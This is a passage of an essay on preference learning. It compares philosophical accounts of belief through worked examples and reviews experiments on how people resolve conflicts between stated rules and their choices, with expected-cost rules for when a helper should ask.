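Schwitzgebel uses these cases to compare five views of belief, although the other philosophers didn't discuss exactly these examples. On Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler's view, Juliet and Ben believe what they say. Gendler argues that a belief should change as soon as the evidence does. Juliet's considered opinion would do that, but her gut reactions would not, so Gendler calls automatic responses like these *aliefs* rather than beliefs. Zimmerman points out that it would be odd to call someone like Ben ignorant, or to try to persuade him with arguments.

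But automatic responses often follow evidence too. Schwitzgebel notes that people who start parking in a new place soon head there without thinking, while many would be slow to give up a political opinion whatever the evidence. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, describes a baseball fielder who uses what he sees to run to where the ball will land, but can't say where that is.

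A learner that adopted Zimmerman and Gendler's view would treat Ben's drive towards the bridge as a habit and send him another way, which is what he needs. But it would also treat the worker's accurate releases as a habit and her answer that parcels fall straight down as her belief. If it then released parcels as she says, they would all land 2 m too far.

David Hunter takes roughly the opposite view. He holds that believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would achieve your goals if it were true. On this view, people can have beliefs they reject, much as a smoker can want a cigarette and wish they didn't. Schwitzgebel sees the appeal, since Juliet's students have to live with how she treats them and she spends little time debating race. But Hunter's view leaves out how she reasons and which side she would take in an argument. A learner that followed Hunter would release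 the worker's parcels correctly, but it would plan Ben's route over the closed bridge and help Juliet mark essays just as she does now.

A third possibility is that people's beliefs change with the situation. Rowbottom's *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?* discusses a Stoic who argues that death is not bad but trembles on the battlefield. He might be 10% confident that death is bad when it seems far off, and 90% confident when it seems close. Moods can have a similar effect, as with someone who believes in God when a child is born but not when the church gossips visit.

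Schwitzgebel objects that Juliet could mark down a black student's essay on racial equality while agreeing with its conclusion, so she seems to have both attitudes at once. Rowbottom replies that very fast shifting would look the same, and that Juliet may be wrong about how strongly she believes in equality. He claims only that shifting explains some of these cases. A learner could use this view by finding out what triggers the shift, much as the two-belief model sets w from the context. When acting for the person, it could go by what they believe when calm, which Rowbottom thinks is what we usually mean when we ask what a changeable person believes.

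Brie Gertler seems to hold that people like Juliet believe both things. In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) explain how that could happen. They think the mind stores beliefs in separate fragments, and that different activities draw on different fragments. The philosopher David Lewis, for example, once believed that a certain street ran north–south, that a railway ran east–west and that the two were parallel. He had never considered the three beliefs together. On this account, Juliet's egalitarian belief guides her speech and planning, while a racist one guides her quick reactions. Ben has stored the fact that the bridge is closed but fails to retrieve it.

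Schwitzgebel doubts that it helps to say Juliet believes both things, because we still have to explain when she acts on each. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that saying so tells us what her mind contains, which is a separate question from what she can retrieve. The distinction is useful to a helper, because if Ben has the right belief but can't retrieve it in time, he needs a reminder as he gets into the car rather than more evidence about the bridge.

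Schwitzgebel thinks Juliet is somewhere in between believing and not believing. A computer that crashes only after printing is neither simply stable nor simply unstable, so it is more careful to say when it crashes. Similarly, "yes, she believes in equality" is a good answer for someone who wants to know which side she will take in a debate, but a bad one for a black student deciding whether to take her class. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that these cases seem to have no clear answer only because the descriptions leave out details that experiments could supply. A learner that adopted Schwitzgebel's view would record what the person says and does in each situation. That record would be excellent for prediction, but it wouldn't settle which part of it the learner should act on when choosing where to send the next parcel.

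The learner doesn't need to settle this argument to interpret and predict choices. It uses the fact that Ben drove as if the bridge were open, and the formula for Q works the same whether that expectation was a belief or an alief. Schwitzgebel later argued, in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (2017), that we should choose a definition of belief partly for its practical effects. In the paper's example, Daniel passionately says that low-paid workers deserve as much respect as anyone but is condescending when he talks to them. Schwitzgebel would rather not say that Daniel fully believes this, because a stricter definition encourages people to examine how they live. That is a good reason for Daniel to adopt the definition, but a helper's purpose is to get people what they want, and deciding what to call their beliefs doesn't achieve that.

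### The case for reflective belief

A more promising candidate is the person's reflective belief, the one they would settle on after seeing the evidence and the conflict between their statements and actions. It can differ from both the belief they currently state and the one they currently act on.

One reason to respect a person's stated belief is that it responds to reasons. If someone shows Ben that the bridge has reopened, he will change his mind. People also tend to identify with beliefs they have thought through. Ben feels foolish when he sees the bridge, and Juliet may be trying to treat her students more fairly. A helper that copied their behaviour would be acting on habits they want to change.

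Ludwig, Mullainathan and Pink similarly argue for algorithms that help people work out what they would choose if they considered all the available information as carefully as they could. Leaving people alone respects their choices but does little about their mistakes. Nudging them, by arranging options so that they tend to pick a particular one, can correct mistakes but requires someone to decide what is good for everybody. An algorithm that helps people think could avoid both problems, provided it doesn't push them towards its own conclusion.

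### The case against going by what people say

A learner can easily mistake a stated belief for a reflective one. The worker may never have thought about falling parcels before the learner asked. She may have made up "straight down" on the spot, and that answer may have no bearing on how she uses the lever. If the learner treats it as her considered view and acts on it, the learner will defeat her actual aim of getting parcels into bins.

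Asking her to think harder isn't enough either. Marley-Payne cites an experiment in which basketball experts who had to analyse their reasons before predicting a game's result were less accurate than those who didn't. In another, people who gave reasons were worse at predicting how long their own relationships would last. Reasoning in words can lead people away from things they know but can't easily express. For the worker, useful reflection would mean watching where her parcels land, because thinking alone could make her surer that they fall straight down.

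Ben's case is the reverse of the worker's, since his statement is right and his driving is wrong.

Juliet's case is more complicated, because the belief that explains her marks most charitably is the one she rejects. Suppose she gives two equally good essays different marks, with the lower one going to a black student. If the learner assumes that she acted on her stated belief in equality, it will infer that she wants black students to do badly. If it assumes that she expected less of the student and so underrated the essay, it will infer that she was trying to reward good work. The second explanation fits better with everything else she does. But a learner that helps her mark should act on her belief in equality, for example by hiding the students' names.

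| Choice | Belief for interpreting it | Belief for predicting the next one like it | Belief for helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker pulls the lever | Parcels carry forward | Parcels carry forward | Parcels carry forward |
| The worker types a release point | Parcels fall straight down | Parcels fall straight down | Parcels carry forward |
| Ben drives towards the bridge | The bridge is open | The bridge is open, unless something reminds him | The bridge is closed |
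| Juliet marks an essay | Black students are less able | Black students are less able, unless she is on her guard | All races are equally able |

In each row, the belief to act on when helping the person is the true one. The person would also accept it on reflection, so the helper doesn't have to choose between the facts and what the person would endorse.

### When the helper may be wrong

That agreement is less certain when the helper isn't sure of the facts. A route planner with an old map would treat Ben's bridge as open. His driving would seem to confirm this, and the planner might dismiss what he says, which is the only accurate evidence it has. The worker might say that tomorrow's parcels will carry only 1.5 m because she has heard that they are made of foam. A learner that ignored her because she was wrong about ordinary parcels would let go half a metre too early.

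The learner can test a belief about parcels by dropping one, but many important questions have no such test. Suppose an investor expects shares to return 3% a year, the helper expects 6%, and safe savings pay 1%. With a risk aversion of 4 and a variance of 0.04, a helper following the Merton rule would put 12.5% of her money in shares using her forecast, and 31% using its own. The helper may have better data, but forecasts of share prices are often wrong, and she would bear any loss. The helper should tell her what each forecast implies, explain why its own is higher, and leave the decision to her.

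Juliet's case is different because her mistakes harm her students. Even if she insisted that her first impressions were accurate, that would be a poor reason to help her act on them.

### Letting people settle the conflict

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, the economists Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested what people do when they see a conflict in their own responses and can resolve it as they like. They asked 110 people, mostly students, whether they wanted certain rules to make choices for them. One rule said that if you choose A over B and B over C, you should choose A over C. The rules could determine how much money participants won, so participants had a reason to pick only the rules they agreed with. Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, many of them from earlier studies in which people broke these rules.

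For each of six sensible rules, about 85% of people wanted to follow it. But those who had picked a rule broke it about as often (30% of the time) as those who hadn't (24%). The researchers then showed people each conflict between a rule they had picked and their own choices, and let them change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

People changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of the 468 conflicts and dropped the rule in 13%. They left the conflict in place in 37%. In the remaining 3%, they either changed their choices and also dropped the rule, or made changes that still broke the rule.

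Some people may have changed their choices just because a researcher pointed out a problem. To check, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as choosing C over A after choosing A over B and B over C. Only about one person in ten picked any given opposite rule. When people broke an opposite rule they had picked, they changed their choices to fit it in 20% of cases and dropped the rule in 35%. So they weren't simply obeying whatever rule they were shown.

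Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, found something similar without asking people to endorse rules first. They showed 596 students where their hypothetical retirement investment choices were inconsistent and let them reconsider. The new choices fitted almost all the standard rules better.

But the results varied greatly between rules. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data because a few people had contributed many of the conflicts and some rules had more questions than others. After they corrected for this, only two of the six rules had clear evidence that people were more likely to change their choices to fit the rule than to fit its opposite. One was the rule about A, B and C. Under the other, someone who would pick A from three options should still pick it when one of the rejected options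 is removed.

They then repeated the experiment online with 451 people, using only the rule about rejected options. On average, people who had picked the rule and broken it corrected 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The effect appeared again for this rule, but it was much smaller than in the original laboratory data, where the same measure gives 71% and 17%. About half of the online participants also picked the opposite rule, which suggests many of them hadn't understood it or weren't paying attention.

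The reanalysis doesn't show that people reject the other four rules. One of the four requires only that you make the same choice whenever you face the same options. People changed their choices in 79% of the cases where they broke it, but so few had picked the opposite rule that there was little to compare this with.

An unresolved conflict is also hard to interpret. People may think the rule shouldn't apply, they may not see how they broke it, which is more likely with complicated rules, or they may be tired. In a version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment where people paid $1 to make their own choice instead of using a rule, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. A learner shouldn't treat an unresolved conflict as support for either the person's words or their actions.

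These experiments involved conflicts between a rule and a choice, while the worker's conflict is about a fact. Hers may be easier to resolve than a conflict over how to choose between lotteries, because a film can show her where parcels land. But the results are a reason not to show her every conflict the learner finds.

### Checking for a misunderstanding

A helper may also want to know whether someone understood a choice before overruling or copying it. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) tested ways of finding this out in *When Are Decisions Improvable?* In their main experiment, 999 people made 20 choices each. Some choices were between lotteries, and others had a right answer that took a little arithmetic, such as choosing between $14 and 0.5 × $30. The researchers also had people fill in a table for each option, giving the chance of each outcome and what it would pay. If someone fills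 in the table wrongly, their choice may rest on a misunderstanding.

Among people who filled in the tables just before choosing, the check worked fairly well on the arithmetic questions. They chose correctly 97% of the time when their tables were right and 65% of the time when the tables were wrong. But the check missed about a quarter of the bad choices and flagged 17% of the good ones. Some of the people whose bad choices it missed had probably worked out both amounts correctly but didn't trust their own arithmetic, since they tended to choose the option that needed no calculation.

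Bernheim and colleagues worry less about those good choices because they think that someone who misunderstands a problem gets it right only by luck. The worker is an exception, because her lever releases are accurate even though she would fail a test that asked where a parcel will land. Such a test fairly checks what she types, but it could lead a helper to "correct" releases that were already right.

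The researchers also looked at whether people's confidence in a choice reveals mistakes. They found that people often report low confidence because the option they picked is risky or because they like both options about equally, even when they don't think they chose badly. Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, dispute this interpretation, arguing that people may be reporting real doubt about which option is best for them. Either way, a helper who sees low confidence has reason to ask the person about the choice but only weak reason to overrule it.

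Bernheim and colleagues say that anyone who wants to overrule people's free choices should meet a high standard of proof. It is therefore worse to label a good choice a mistake than to miss a bad one. The same standard applies to a preference learner, but the learner can often ask the person instead of overruling them.

### When to ask

If the learner only needs to know where a parcel should go, it can ask "which bin is this for?" and leave physics out of it. The question takes some of the worker's time, so it is worth asking when

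cost of asking < chance of error × cost of the wrong bin

Earlier, the learner combined the worker's statement with one single-bin drop and put the probability of the far bin at 0.65. If it sends the parcel there without asking, it has a 0.35 chance of being wrong, so it should ask if asking is less than 0.35 times as bad as misplacing the parcel. With all five drops, the probability was 0.90, so asking would have to be less than 0.10 times as bad.

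Suppose she takes 10 seconds to answer and 60 seconds to move a misplaced parcel. At 0.65, guessing would take up an average of 0.35 × 60 = 21 seconds of her time, so the learner should ask. At 0.90, guessing would take up an average of 6 seconds, so it should go ahead without asking.

The rule assumes that her answer is always right. If she misspeaks 5% of the time, asking at 0.65 lowers the chance of a mistake by only 0.30. That saves 18 seconds on average, which is still more than the 10 seconds it takes to ask. If one answer would settle where the next ten parcels go, asking could be worthwhile even at 0.90, because ten wrong guesses would take up 600 seconds of her time, and a 0.10 chance of that is an expected loss of 60 seconds.

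One kind of mistake may also be worse than the other. If a van is about to collect the far bin, a parcel wrongly sent there might take 180 seconds to recover. If the probability that she wants the far bin is 0.65, sending the parcel there loses an average of 0.35 × 180 = 63 seconds, and sending it to the near bin loses 0.65 × 60 = 39. If the learner can't ask, it should choose the near bin, even though she more likely wants the far one. If it can ask, doing so saves time on average as long as it takes less than 39 seconds.

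All of this depends on the learner having realistic probabilities. When the worker types a release point over the near bin, a learner that assumes she has one belief gives the far bin a probability of 0.90 and doesn't ask. A learner that uses the two-belief model gives it 0.39. A learner that thinks the two models are equally likely should average them, which gives about 0.65, and should then ask. Choosing one model too early makes a learner overconfident, so it may not ask the question that would have shown the mistake.

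### How the question can steer the answer

Sometimes the learner needs to show the worker that her beliefs conflict, perhaps because she is about to type release points for a hundred parcels. How it does this can influence which belief she gives up.

*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts two kinds of experiment. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's, people approve a rule in the abstract and then see where they broke it. In Humphrey and Kruse's, the researchers confront people without asking them to approve the rule first. Bayle and colleagues report that Humphrey and Kruse's participants kept breaking one of the rules even after reading arguments for it. Nielsen and Rehbeck prefer to get people's approval first, so that those who change their answers are taking their own advice, not reacting to an expert who has embarrassed them. But people who have just approved a rule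 may feel obliged to stick to it.

The options on the screen may also matter. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment, people could leave a conflict alone by doing nothing. In their online version, people had to say whether to keep their choices or switch to the ones the rule implied. They tested only one rule in both versions. In the laboratory, people changed their choices to fit that rule in 34% of conflicts and to fit its opposite in 24%. Online, both figures were 31%. An easy way to accept the rule's choices may have led some people online to accept them whatever the rule was, though the small numbers in the laboratory and less attentive people online could also explain the difference.

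The same thing could happen to the worker. If the learner first has her agree that parcels fall straight down, then lists her lever releases as exceptions, she may start releasing parcels directly over the bin and miss. If it starts by praising her releases, she may give up her statement without understanding why. It would be better to mark three places on one picture of the floor: where she said a parcel would land, where her releases imply she expects it to land, and where it landed. She should be able to change either belief or neither, with no default.

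The learner should also show her the result of anything it proposes. If it only asks her to approve a release point directly over the near bin for a parcel meant for the far one, she will probably refuse, because she expects the parcel to drop into the near bin. A film of a parcel leaving that point and landing in the far bin would show her that the parcel goes where she wants.
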